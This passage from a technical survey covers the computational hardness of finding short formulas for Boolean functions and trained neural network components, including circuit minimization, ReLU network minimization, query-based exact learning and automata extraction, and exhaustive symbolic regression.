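Researchers have asked whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete since the theory of NP-completeness began. In a talk, Hirahara (2022) recounts that Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, at first thought his results not worth publishing. Levin wanted to show that more popular problems, including factoring, graph isomorphism and minimum circuit size, were NP-complete, but Andrey Kolmogorov told him to publish anyway.

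A proof of NP-hardness is difficult because the reduction must turn "no" instances into tables that have no small circuit, and proving that a particular function has no small circuit is one of the hardest tasks in complexity theory. As Cavalar and colleagues summarize it, Kabanets and Cai showed in 2000 that a polynomial-time reduction meeting a mild technical condition would settle questions about the limits of small circuits that seem far from being solved.

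There is indirect evidence that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) reduces an NP-hard problem to it when circuits have an extra kind of gate that looks up values of a completely random function. Replacing the random function with a real cryptographic hash function yields candidate reductions for ordinary circuits, though nobody has proved that they work. By contrast, *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) gives a negative result for the approximate problem of telling small circuit sizes from much larger ones. Under cryptographic assumptions, it rules out reductions that also translate the solutions of one problem into solutions of the other. Most textbook reductions do this, including the one from set cover, but more general reductions remain possible.

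Cryptography gives a reason to expect the problem to be hard, even without a proof of NP-completeness. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist. These functions have small circuits, but no fast algorithm can distinguish their tables from random ones. A random table almost certainly has no small circuit, so an algorithm that quickly found the minimum circuit size of any table could distinguish the two and would break much of modern cryptography.

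The NP-completeness question appears to have remained open through the autumn of 2026, when AI systems solved many old problems. In July, Cavalar and colleagues still treated a proof as a goal. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. The highlights in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) include the unique games conjecture and faster matrix multiplication, but nothing on minimum circuit size. On October 14, the survey by Goldberg and colleagues still listed NP-completeness as unproved for a related problem, which asks whether a short program can print a given string within a time limit. P versus NP was also still open in early November, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

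One result on complete tables did lose the assumption it depended on that autumn. Ilango had proved that if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the size of the smallest *formula* for a complete table. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables. In the last week of October, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new 3-SAT algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n) steps, and this exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero.

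Ilango's theorem is still correct as an implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer provides evidence about formulas. Its conclusion may well still be true, and Fortnow makes the same point about the hypothesis's consequences in general. He also doubts that any version of the new algorithm will ever outperform the solvers engineers already use.

The refutation also undercuts the main theorems of Cavalar and colleagues, which assume a randomized form of the hypothesis. The theorems concern lists of examples and monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish lists that a small formula fits from lists that even a much larger circuit cannot fit, where "much larger" can mean any chosen power of n. Such an algorithm therefore couldn't estimate the minimum size even very roughly. The construction still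 gives a weaker result without the hypothesis. It turns a 3-SAT instance with n variables into a list of length about 2^√n, up to a constant in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for the lists would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, again up to a constant in the exponent, which is vastly faster than OpenAI's algorithm.

### A formula or a network

Finding a short formula for a trained network most resembles shortening a formula one already has. The *minimum equivalent expression* problem is to decide, given a Boolean formula φ and a number k, whether φ has an equivalent formula in which variables occur at most k times in total. A formula with k variable occurrences has k − 1 ANDs and ORs, so k is about half the number of nodes, not counting negations.

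The question is whether *there exists* a formula ψ of size at most k such that, *for all* inputs x, ψ(x) = φ(x). It resembles a two-move game in which one player proposes ψ and the other looks for an input where ψ and φ differ.

Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, presents a proof, found jointly with Christopher Umans, that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Garey and Johnson's standard textbook had listed this as open in 1979. The proof uses a Turing reduction, which may call a solver for the target problem several times instead of translating one instance into one other instance. The extra calls are needed to find the minimum size of one part of the formula, which determines the threshold k. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, presents a proof found by the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 that avoids these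 calls by using an ordinary reduction in which the threshold is set directly.

Both proofs start from a covering problem. Several simple conditions between them hold in every case, and the question is whether k of them are enough. Take the conditions x, ¬x and y, where ¬ means "not". The first two are enough, since one of them always holds. Jaakkola's construction adds a switch p for each condition and two further variables, q and r, and combines them, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

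```
φ = [ (¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 ∨ ¬p3) ∧ ((p1 ∧ x) ∨ (p2 ∧ ¬x) ∨ (p3 ∧ y)) ]
    ∨ [ r ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 ∨ ¬p3) ]
```

The last ¬p3 is superfluous. Deleting it could change the formula's value only when r, q, p1 and p2 are true and p3 is false, and in that case the first bracket is already true. Its left half holds because p3 is false, and its right half holds because either x or ¬x is true. For the same reason, one can delete the final mention of every switch whose condition is not needed, so choosing fewer conditions gives a shorter formula. To check that the deletion is safe, one has to check that the remaining conditions cover every case. This is obvious for x and ¬x, but coNP-complete for complicated conditions.

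The reduction must also ensure that no rearranged formula is even shorter. Jaakkola replaces each switch, and q and r, with an AND of many new variables, so every mention of one adds substantially to the formula's length. In the example, each mention of a switch adds 4, and each mention of q or r adds 40. The original formula then has length 119 and the shortened one 115, which is exactly the threshold that the construction sets for a choice of two conditions.

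Programs that shorten formulas often call a solver to check whether two formulas are equivalent. Buchfuhrer notes that even if the solver could decide every NP or coNP problem instantly, no polynomial-time algorithm could use it to find the shortest formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, because finding the shortest formula is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Few theorists expect such a collapse, which would make the hierarchy's higher levels all the same. Chip designers still routinely shorten fairly large formulas with heuristics.

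The theorem extends to neural networks because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. When x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is their AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is their OR, and 1 − x is the negation of x. Any Boolean formula can therefore be quickly rewritten as a ReLU network of similar size. Finding the shortest Boolean formula for such a network is at least as hard as the minimum equivalent expression problem, because a method that could do it for every such network would also solve that problem.

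Jaakkola came to the problem from explainable AI, where a *global* explanation describes a model's behaviour on all inputs. A completely faithful global explanation is itself a formula for the same function, so it can only be improved by making it easier to understand. Size is one natural measure of how easy a formula is to understand, but it depends heavily on the primitive set. Buchfuhrer's example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. With exclusive-or gates, a formula for the parity of 20 inputs needs to mention each input only once. Written as an OR of ANDs, it needs a separate term for each of the 524,288 inputs with odd parity, and every term mentions all 20 variables. Someone who searched only for ORs of ANDs would therefore find a network component that computes parity extremely complicated.

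### Replacing a ReLU network with a smaller one

Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studies a version in which both the target and its replacement are neural networks. The target is a ReLU network of any depth with rational weights. The task is to find the fewest hidden neurons a network with two hidden layers needs to come within a tolerance ε of the target. In the simplest case, the distance between two networks is the total area or volume between their graphs, over all possible inputs. Lee proves that computing the minimum number of neurons is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs and outputs, even one of each.

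Even a network with a single input can encode a hard problem. Lee turns a 3-SAT formula into such a network by using the binary digits of the input to represent a whole assignment. With three variables, the assignment true, false, true becomes the digits 101. A further 1 places the number in the middle of the interval reserved for that assignment, which gives 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The network extracts the digits one at a time. A steep ramp outputs the digit, which is 1 if the number is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, and the network then doubles the number and subtracts that digit. Starting from 0.6875, it extracts 1 and leaves 0.375, extracts 0 and leaves 0.75, then extracts 1.

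Next, the network tests each clause with one neuron, ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are the values of the clause's three entries. The result is 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true. A final neuron starts from 1, subtracts the results for all clauses and a penalty for any digit that falls partway up the ramp, and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 on a short interval around each number that encodes a satisfying assignment. If the 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment, the output is 0 for every number between 0 and 1, and a further step makes it 0 everywhere else.

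Lee also adds a bump elsewhere, smaller than the tolerance, so that the target is never exactly zero. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a network that always outputs 0 is therefore close enough, and the minimum is zero hidden neurons. If it is satisfiable, the constant 0 is too far from the target. Any network close to the target must then be nonzero somewhere, and it must be zero far away, because otherwise its distance from the target would be infinite. A ReLU network cannot do that if no layer has more neurons than there are inputs. With d inputs, one layer needs at least d + 1 neurons and the other at least one, so the minimum is at least d + 2. For d = 1 this bound is three, and three neurons can produce such a bump. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) is a triangle that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1.

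The difficulty thus lies in checking all inputs to tell whether the target is essentially zero, which comes before any search for an elegant replacement. The proof would work equally well for many other measures of size. The gap also means that an algorithm that guaranteed a network at most ten times, or even a million times, larger than necessary would have to return zero neurons whenever the minimum is zero, and would therefore solve 3-SAT. The theorem thus rules out fast approximation within any fixed factor, though not heuristics without guarantees. This conflicts with Lee's reading of the theorem as a justification for both heuristic and approximate methods.

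Lee's targets don't look much like trained components. With 100 variables and one input, the target has around 200 layers, its ramps have a slope of about 10³¹, and the tolerance is about 5 × 10⁻³². A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, too few to encode 100 variables. If the input is a single 32-bit number, a computer can try all 4.3 billion possible values.

This reassurance does not extend to components with many inputs. Lee's construction needs extreme slopes only because it packs all the variables into one number. A component with thousands of inputs can give each variable its own input, and neurons acting as logic gates can then test the clauses with small whole-number weights. Deciding whether such a network outputs anything but zero on some binary input is still NP-hard. Its weights can have the same size and precision as those of a trained network,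 but someone chose them to encode a logic puzzle, while training adjusts weights to predict data. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained components also respond to rare inputs that are hard to find.

### Deliberately unreadable programs

Someone building a network could deliberately make its weights even less informative. Cryptographers study *program obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves identically but its code is unreadable. The best-studied form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same length and behaviour, no fast algorithm can tell which of them the obfuscated code came from. For example, no fast algorithm can tell whether the original was a short formula padded with useless steps or an equally long tangle of code that computes the same function. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) assume that very secure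 obfuscators of this kind exist and that no proof system for propositional logic is close to optimal. They then prove that even an approximate version of the minimum circuit size problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions when the function is given as a circuit instead of a table. If those assumptions hold, a network can have a short description that no fast general method can find, even with access to all the weights. Trained networks may still be much easier to read than obfuscated programs, because ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything.

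## What noise-free queries to the network make easier

The theorems about fitting data assume a fixed dataset, but a researcher who has the trained network can generate new data by running it. These data have no measurement noise, because the network gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The researcher can also choose the inputs and run as many as computing resources allow. The software that trains networks can compute the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input, using about as much computation as a few runs. It can also record every intermediate value in the network.

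### Reading off coefficients

Suppose an additive formula m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ has unknown whole-number coefficients. A single data row with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and label 60 leaves a subset-sum problem with six solutions. If a network computes the formula, three queries recover the coefficients, since (1, 0, 0) returns m₁, (0, 1, 0) returns m₂ and (0, 0, 1) returns m₃. If all the coefficients are below 100, one query is enough. The input (1, 100, 10000) returns m₁ + 100m₂ + 10000m₃, so an output of 20,005 means m₁ = 5, m₂ = 0 and m₃ = 2.

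The row was hard because it gave one equation for three unknowns. Noise played no part, since the label 60 was exact. Any three rows with linearly independent inputs would also be enough, even if nobody chose them, because three unknowns can then be found by linear algebra. This removes the need to search among whole-number solutions, which arises when there are too few equations to determine the coefficients. Two difficulties remain, because three outputs are not enough to establish that the function is additive, and knowing all the coefficients does not shorten a long formula.

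Exact labels do help with other formulas. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, prove that finding the single ReLU neuron with the lowest squared error on a table is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if some neuron fits perfectly. With a perfect fit, each positive label y gives an equation, w·x + b = y, and each zero label gives an inequality, w·x + b ≤ 0, so linear programming can find the neuron. With noisy labels, one can no longer tell which rows should give equations and which should give inequalities. For a sum of two ReLU neurons, even deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard, since a positive label does not show which neurons were active.

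Queries remove this obstacle too. Along a straight line through the input space, a sum of ReLU neurons consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. For 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), the gradient is (0, 0) on one side of the kink and (3, 6) on the other. The difference gives the neuron's weights, multiplied by 3, and the position of the kink gives the constant. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries, in time polynomial in all the relevant parameters.

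Access to intermediate values makes even the search for kinks unnecessary. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) outputs zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which reveals almost nothing. Just before the ReLU, the values at these inputs are −4, −3 and −2. The first is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 1 and 2.

### Polynomials and attention heads

A polynomial in one variable of degree at most D has D + 1 coefficients, and its values at D + 1 different inputs determine them. For example, x(x + 1) is the only polynomial of degree at most two that passes through (1, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 12). If the degree could be three, a fourth query would be necessary. A polynomial in n variables of total degree at most D has (n + D)!/(n!·D!) coefficients, and that many well-placed queries are enough to determine them. Fewer are never enough, because some nonzero polynomial of total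 degree at most D is then zero at every chosen input, and adding it to the original polynomial would change none of the answers.

| Variables | Degree at most | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 286 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 8,394,753 |
| 4,096 | 3 | about 11.5 billion |

Gradients reduce these numbers considerably. The gradient of a quadratic polynomial changes linearly, so for 4,096 variables, the gradients at the origin and the 4,096 unit vectors, plus one output, give all 8.4 million coefficients. It also helps if most coefficients are zero. Ben-Or and Tiwari showed in 1988 that 2t queries are enough to recover a polynomial with at most t terms. Their inputs are powers of different primes, such as (2, 3, 5) and (4, 9, 25). At (2, 3, 5), the term x₁²x₂ has the value 12, and no other term does, because 12 has only one prime factorization. However, these values soon become too large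 for floating-point arithmetic to represent exactly.

A polynomial built up in layers can be learned from relatively few queries even when its degree is very high. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns a class of multi-layer polynomial networks in polynomial time when the number of layers and the degree of each layer are fixed. If the network's other parameters and the desired accuracy are also fixed, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The algorithm produces an approximation with a small average error on normally distributed inputs, not an exact formula.

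An attention head can be recovered exactly by a simple method, even though it is not a polynomial. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a head that outputs one number, a weighted average of v·x over the vectors x in the sequence. The weights come from scores determined by a matrix W. If the sequence contains only one vector, its weight is 1, so querying the d unit vectors one at a time gives the entries of v. If it contains two, the output shows how the weight is split between them. Suppose v·x is 8 for the first vector and 0 for the second, and the head outputs 2. The first vector then has weight 1/4, so its score is ln 3, or about 1.1, lower than the second's. Each difference in scores gives a linear equation in the entries of W, and d² of these equations determine the matrix. For d = 4,096, that takes about 17 million queries. Far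 fewer are enough when W has low rank, as it usually does in practice.

The method needs accurate outputs, because when one weight is almost 1, a tiny error in the output becomes a large error in the score. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that choosing inputs to avoid such extremes keeps the number of queries polynomial, under mild conditions on v and W. With several heads, no number of queries can always determine the parameters. For example, if two heads have the same W, only the sum of their vectors v affects the output. This is a problem for copying the weights but not for finding a formula, because parameters that no query can distinguish compute the same function.

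Anyone with the network's file can read W and v, so this kind of recovery mostly interests people who want to copy a model they can only reach through an interface. It returns the network's own formula, which is long. Queries are most useful for finding a readable description when the component belongs to a much simpler class than its architecture suggests, such as additive formulas or polynomials with few terms.

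### Learning automata exactly

Computer scientists have studied such classes since the 1980s under the name *exact learning*. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) describes several ways a learner can get information about an unknown function. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input and receives the function's output, as in the queries above. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong.

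Angluin's best-known algorithm, L*, learns finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Suppose the unknown automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s whose number of 1s is divisible by three. L* finds that the empty string is accepted and the string 1 is rejected, so there must be at least two states. The strings 10 and 11 are also rejected, so nothing yet distinguishes them from 1, and L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The counterexample 111 proves this wrong. Adding a 1 to 1 gives 11, which is rejected, but adding a 1 to 11 gives 111, which is accepted, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states. The next proposal has three states and is correct.

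Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, but L* can find the smallest automaton in polynomial time if it can use both membership and equivalence queries (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*).

The learner needs both membership and equivalence queries. An automaton with 22 states can accept a single secret string of 20 bits and reject everything else. A learner using only membership queries may have to try 1,048,575 strings before it identifies the secret one. With one equivalence query, the learner can propose an automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string. Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that equivalence queries alone are not enough for automata in general either. A network with a special response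 to one rare input is as hard to describe from membership queries as this automaton.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a vector called the hidden state. They answered membership queries by running the network. They could only approximate equivalence queries, which they did by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, treating each region as a state of a second automaton, and comparing that automaton with the one L* proposed. If the two automata disagreed about a string, running the network on it showed which was wrong. If the proposal was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, so Weiss et al. split one. The network may differ from both automata even when they agree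 with each other.

For seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered the original in 36. The method was also tested on networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do at every nesting depth. It extracted automata that were correct to a depth of eight, compared with two or three when random strings were used to test for equivalence.

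*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) extends the idea to automata with numerical weights, and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines L* with statistical tests to find inputs that a network misclassifies. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simpler method that reads the automaton directly from the hidden states and merges those that have become identical. Adriaensen and Maene adapted Weiss and colleagues' method to small one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output layer as the states. For five of their seven languages, they recovered the target machine in all three training runs. The clear failure was parity, where the transformers had not learned to handle strings longer than those in their training data. On long strings, the extracted machines matched the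 transformers' predictions only about half the time.

### Learning Boolean circuits with an NP oracle

Boolean circuits lack the convenient structure of automata. *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning* (Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues, 1996) proves that a randomized algorithm can learn Boolean circuits in general exactly in polynomial time if it can make equivalence queries and has an *NP oracle*, an imaginary solver that answers any NP question in one step.

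*Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* (Aaronson, 2006) explains the method as a process of elimination. Suppose some circuit with 1,000 gates computes a function of 20 bits. There are fewer than 2²²⁰⁰⁰ circuits of that size. The algorithm asks the oracle for an input on which at least a third of the remaining circuits are wrong, looks up the correct output and discards those circuits. After fewer than 38,000 rounds, no such input is left, so for every input, more than two thirds of the surviving circuits are right. The algorithm then draws a moderate number of survivors at random, again with the oracle's help, and combines them into one circuit that outputs the majority answer.

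Aaronson notes that if the function already has a circuit, this method finds an equivalent one whose size is within a factor O(n/log n) of the smallest, where n is the number of input bits. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) gives a slightly weaker bound, roughly a factor of n. An NP oracle is probably not enough to find the exact minimum, so at least part of what makes minimization harder than NP is getting from a fairly small circuit to the smallest one.

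In practice, a solver for propositional logic would have to replace the oracle. Someone with the network's weights could also use the solver to answer equivalence queries, though this can take a great deal of computation for a large component. The guarantee is too weak to produce anything readable. For a component that takes in 4,096 numbers of 32 bits, n = 131,072 and n/log₂ n is about 7,700. The result is also a majority vote among random circuits, which explains very little.

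Tamon also describes a result about membership queries alone. If polynomially many queries always provide enough information to identify a function within some class, then a learner with an NP oracle can do the remaining computation in expected polynomial time. Without the oracle, that computation can be hard even though the queries provide enough information.

### What stays hard

Most hardness results for learning networks allow the learner to return any program that predicts the outputs well on average, even if it is long or unreadable. Chen and colleagues prove that finding such a program is hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even when every label is exact and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Their proof relies on a cryptographic problem called *learning with rounding*.

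In a toy version of this problem, s is a secret list of whole numbers from 0 to 96. Each example consists of a random list a and whether the remainder of a·s after division by 97 is above 48. If the examples included the exact remainders, linear algebra would find s from enough of them, as with the additive formula. Rounding each remainder to a single bit prevents this, and cryptographers believe that, for suitable sizes, no fast algorithm finds s from random examples.

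Choosing the inputs makes the toy problem easy. Suppose the first secret number is 38. Queries that put 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in the first position and zeros elsewhere produce the remainders 38, 76, 55, 13, 26, 52 and 7, so the answers are no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no. With 0 for no and 1 for yes, these are the first seven binary digits of 38/97, 0.0110010, and 38 is the only whole number that fits. Seven queries for each position reveal the whole secret. Random inputs almost never have this form.

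Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, gives stronger evidence that learning from random examples is hard. The theorem again concerns two hidden layers and exact labels, with inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. It shows that even a quantum computer cannot learn such networks in polynomial time, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. Trying every possibility would identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to its length, but would take far too long. The theorem does not cover learners that choose their inputs.

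For deeper networks, choosing the inputs does not help in general. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some fixed number of layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all ReLU networks from queries, even approximately, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds. Their proof uses the fact that small ReLU networks can compute pseudorandom functions. Queries suffice for networks with one hidden layer, but Chen and colleagues left open the cases between that depth and the one in their proof. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) addresses another of their open questions, about learning sums of ReLU neurons from examples.

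How much queries help also depends on the description language. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves, under cryptographic and related assumptions, that even with membership queries no fast algorithm learns all short regular expressions when the inputs may follow any distribution. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, describe exactly the same languages as finite automata. The result is still consistent with L*, because the running time of L* depends on the number of states, and a short regular expression can require an automaton with exponentially many.

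*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such results show only that expressive classes can contain cryptographic problems, not that practical networks are impossible to learn. The theorems also assume that the learner cannot see the weights. In a network that computes a pseudorandom function, the secret key is part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can predict every output by running the network. The theorems therefore limit symbolic distillation, which uses only inputs and outputs, much more than methods that inspect the network. Defeating those methods as well would require obfuscating the network.

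### Inputs that a component never receives

A drawback of choosing inputs freely is that queries can reveal distinctions that never affect the network's behaviour. Suppose a component computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, but the earlier layers always make x₁ and x₂ equal. Querying the component at the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly returns 2 and 3, but the shorter formula 5x₁ is also exact on every input the component actually receives.

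*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) notes that researchers long considered invented queries impractical because the inputs could be unnatural or hard to interpret. A human expert may be unable to label a meaningless image. A network always produces an output, but training may never have influenced that output. For example, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, and the transformers did not learn the state that a correct automaton needs for strings that are already invalid.

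Such behaviour can ruin an exact description. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses that made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* then had to account for more and more of these errors. After about three minutes it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the extraction never finished. A much simpler automaton would have matched the network on all 42,000 strings.

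In other cases, restricting the domain makes the formula simpler. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines networks trained on small images and finds neurons that stay active on practically all random inputs. Finding an input that switches one off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth, which makes the weights harder to steal. But an active ReLU neuron passes its input through unchanged, so the formula can leave out the ReLU and remain exact wherever the neuron stays active.

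Deciding which inputs can safely be ignored is harder. A list of recorded inputs leaves out rare ones, and the set of all vectors that the earlier layers can produce may have no short description. Queries do not solve this problem. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that they help little when a learner must also certify its own error on an unknown distribution of inputs. For an email filter, "25.net" may be an unimportant oddity, but an attacker looking for strings that the filter wrongly accepts would start with such inputs.

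## Exact search algorithms and the size of formula they can reach

Noise-free queries provide as much data as any search could use, but they don't reduce the number of candidate formulas. An exact method must test each candidate or prove that it belongs to a group that cannot contain the best formula.

### Counting the candidates

A tree with k binary operations has k + 1 leaves, and therefore 2k + 1 nodes. The number of possible shapes is the Catalan number (2k)!/(k!(k + 1)!), which is 2 for two operations, 42 for five and 16,796 for ten. Each branching point can hold any of b operations, and each leaf any of v symbols (the variables and constants). Altogether there are Catalan(k) × bᵏ × vᵏ⁺¹ trees. With the four arithmetic operations, that makes:

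| Operations | Nodes | 3 leaf symbols | 32 leaf symbols | 4,096 leaf symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 864 | 1 million | 2.2 trillion |
| 5 | 11 | 31 million | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 21 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10⁴⁹ |

The number of inputs affects the number of trees to search as much as the size of the formula does. For formulas with five operations and 3 leaf symbols, raising the number of symbols to 32 adds about as many trees as raising the number of operations to nine.

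If k is fixed, the count is a polynomial in v, so trying every formula takes polynomial time. This is still impractical for large components because of the exponent. With five operations, the exponent is six, so doubling v multiplies the work by 64. At a billion formulas per second, such a search over 4,096 leaf symbols would take about six billion years. The fixed-parameter result for small formulas in *How Hard Is Science?* avoids this exponent because it assumes a fixed primitive set, which also fixes v.

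These figures leave out functions of one argument, such as sin, which would increase the count. They include many duplicates, such as x + 1 and 1 + x.

### Enumeration without duplicates

The most direct exact method lists every formula up to some size, fits the constants in each and keeps the best. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) does this for formulas in one variable with up to ten nodes. The formulas are built from x, an adjustable constant θ, the reciprocal, powers and the four arithmetic operations.

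The program first lists the possible tree shapes and fills each one with every suitable combination of symbols, which produces 5.2 million formulas. It then uses algebra software to remove duplicates. Some differ only in order, like θ + x and x + θ. Others are equivalent because the constants are free to vary. For example, θx and x/θ describe the same lines, and θ₀ + θ₁ + x can be written as θ + x. This leaves 134,234 formulas. Finally, a numerical optimizer fits the constants in each, starting from up to 30 random points.

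Listing the ten-node formulas and finding the duplicates took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that with n primitives and c nodes the time grows roughly as (1.5n)ᶜ, so with their eight primitives each further node multiplies the time by 12. At that rate, 15 nodes would take the same machine more than 20 years. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, estimates that a full ten-node run takes about 200 CPU-hours and expects even far greater computing power to add no more than about one node. In a cosmological application, *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) gives the limit as eight or nine nodes.

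The method finds the best formula of each size if the optimizer finds the best constants, which it usually does. Under the same condition, if every formula of up to ten nodes misses at least one recorded output of a component, then no formula in the search space equals the component. Unlike a perfect fit, this negative result needs no further check. The list of formulas can be reused because only the constants depend on the data, so someone studying thousands of neurons with one input each would need to generate it only once.

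Bartlett and colleagues also show that the amount of data needed depends heavily on noise. They simulated measurements of the expansion of the universe from the standard equation, which has the form θ₀ + θ₁x³, and ranked all formulas by how compactly each one, together with its errors, describes the data. With measurement errors of 20%, the correct equation came first only with about 1,000 measurements, while ten were enough with errors of 5%. Because a network's outputs are noise-free, a very small table of them may identify the right formula if the search space contains it.

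*Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues, 2021) allows several variables but restricts the form of the formulas. Its grammar produces sums of products such as xy + xz but not the factored form x(y + z), and it forbids one nonlinear function inside another, as in sin(log x). The grammar still produces some duplicates, such as xy and yx. To catch them, the program puts the parts of each formula into a standard order, computes a hash (a short code that equivalent formulas share), and skips any formula whose hash has already occurred.

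In principle this search is exhaustive, but Kammerer and colleagues allowed up to 20 mentions of variables and stopped after 200,000 formulas, a tiny part of that space. In these tests the method was therefore a heuristic, steered towards partial sums that already fitted well. When it found a good fit, it did so within ten minutes. Otherwise it could run for days. Its most striking success was

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₁x₇x₉ + x₃x₆x₁₀,

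which has 23 nodes. With ten variables and only + and ×, there are about 10²⁰ trees of that size. The search could build this formula one term at a time because each correct term improves the fit on its own. Genetic programming still had a typical error of 7% of the variance on the same data. A weakness of the enumeration is that it visits each structure only once. If the optimizer gets stuck on poor constants for the correct structure, the search discards it for good.

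Faster hardware lets exhaustive search reach larger formulas, but the number of candidates soon becomes too large. *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests hundreds of millions of formulas within seconds on a graphics processor. Much of the speed comes from computing shared parts only once, such as the x₁ + x₂ in sin(x₁ + x₂) and exp(x₁ + x₂). The program builds formulas in layers, applying every operation to everything in the layer below. With three variables and four binary operations, the first layer has 4 × 3² = 36 formulas, the second has 4 × 36² = 5,184 and the third has about 107 million. A fourth would have 4.6 × 10¹⁶. Ruan and colleagues typically stop at three layers. To reach deeper formulas, they use a heuristic, such as genetic programming, to choose larger expressions that replace the plain variables. Each inner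 search covers every formula its layers can build from those expressions, but the method as a whole is not guaranteed to find the right formula.

### Ruling out groups of formulas with bounds

*Mixed-integer nonlinear programming* can eliminate many formulas at once. It deals with optimization problems that have both whole-number and continuous unknowns, related by equations that may be nonlinear. Kim, Leyffer and Balaprakash (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Expressions*, improve a formulation that Cozad and Sahinidis published in 2018. It starts from a tree with numbered, empty positions:

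```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
```

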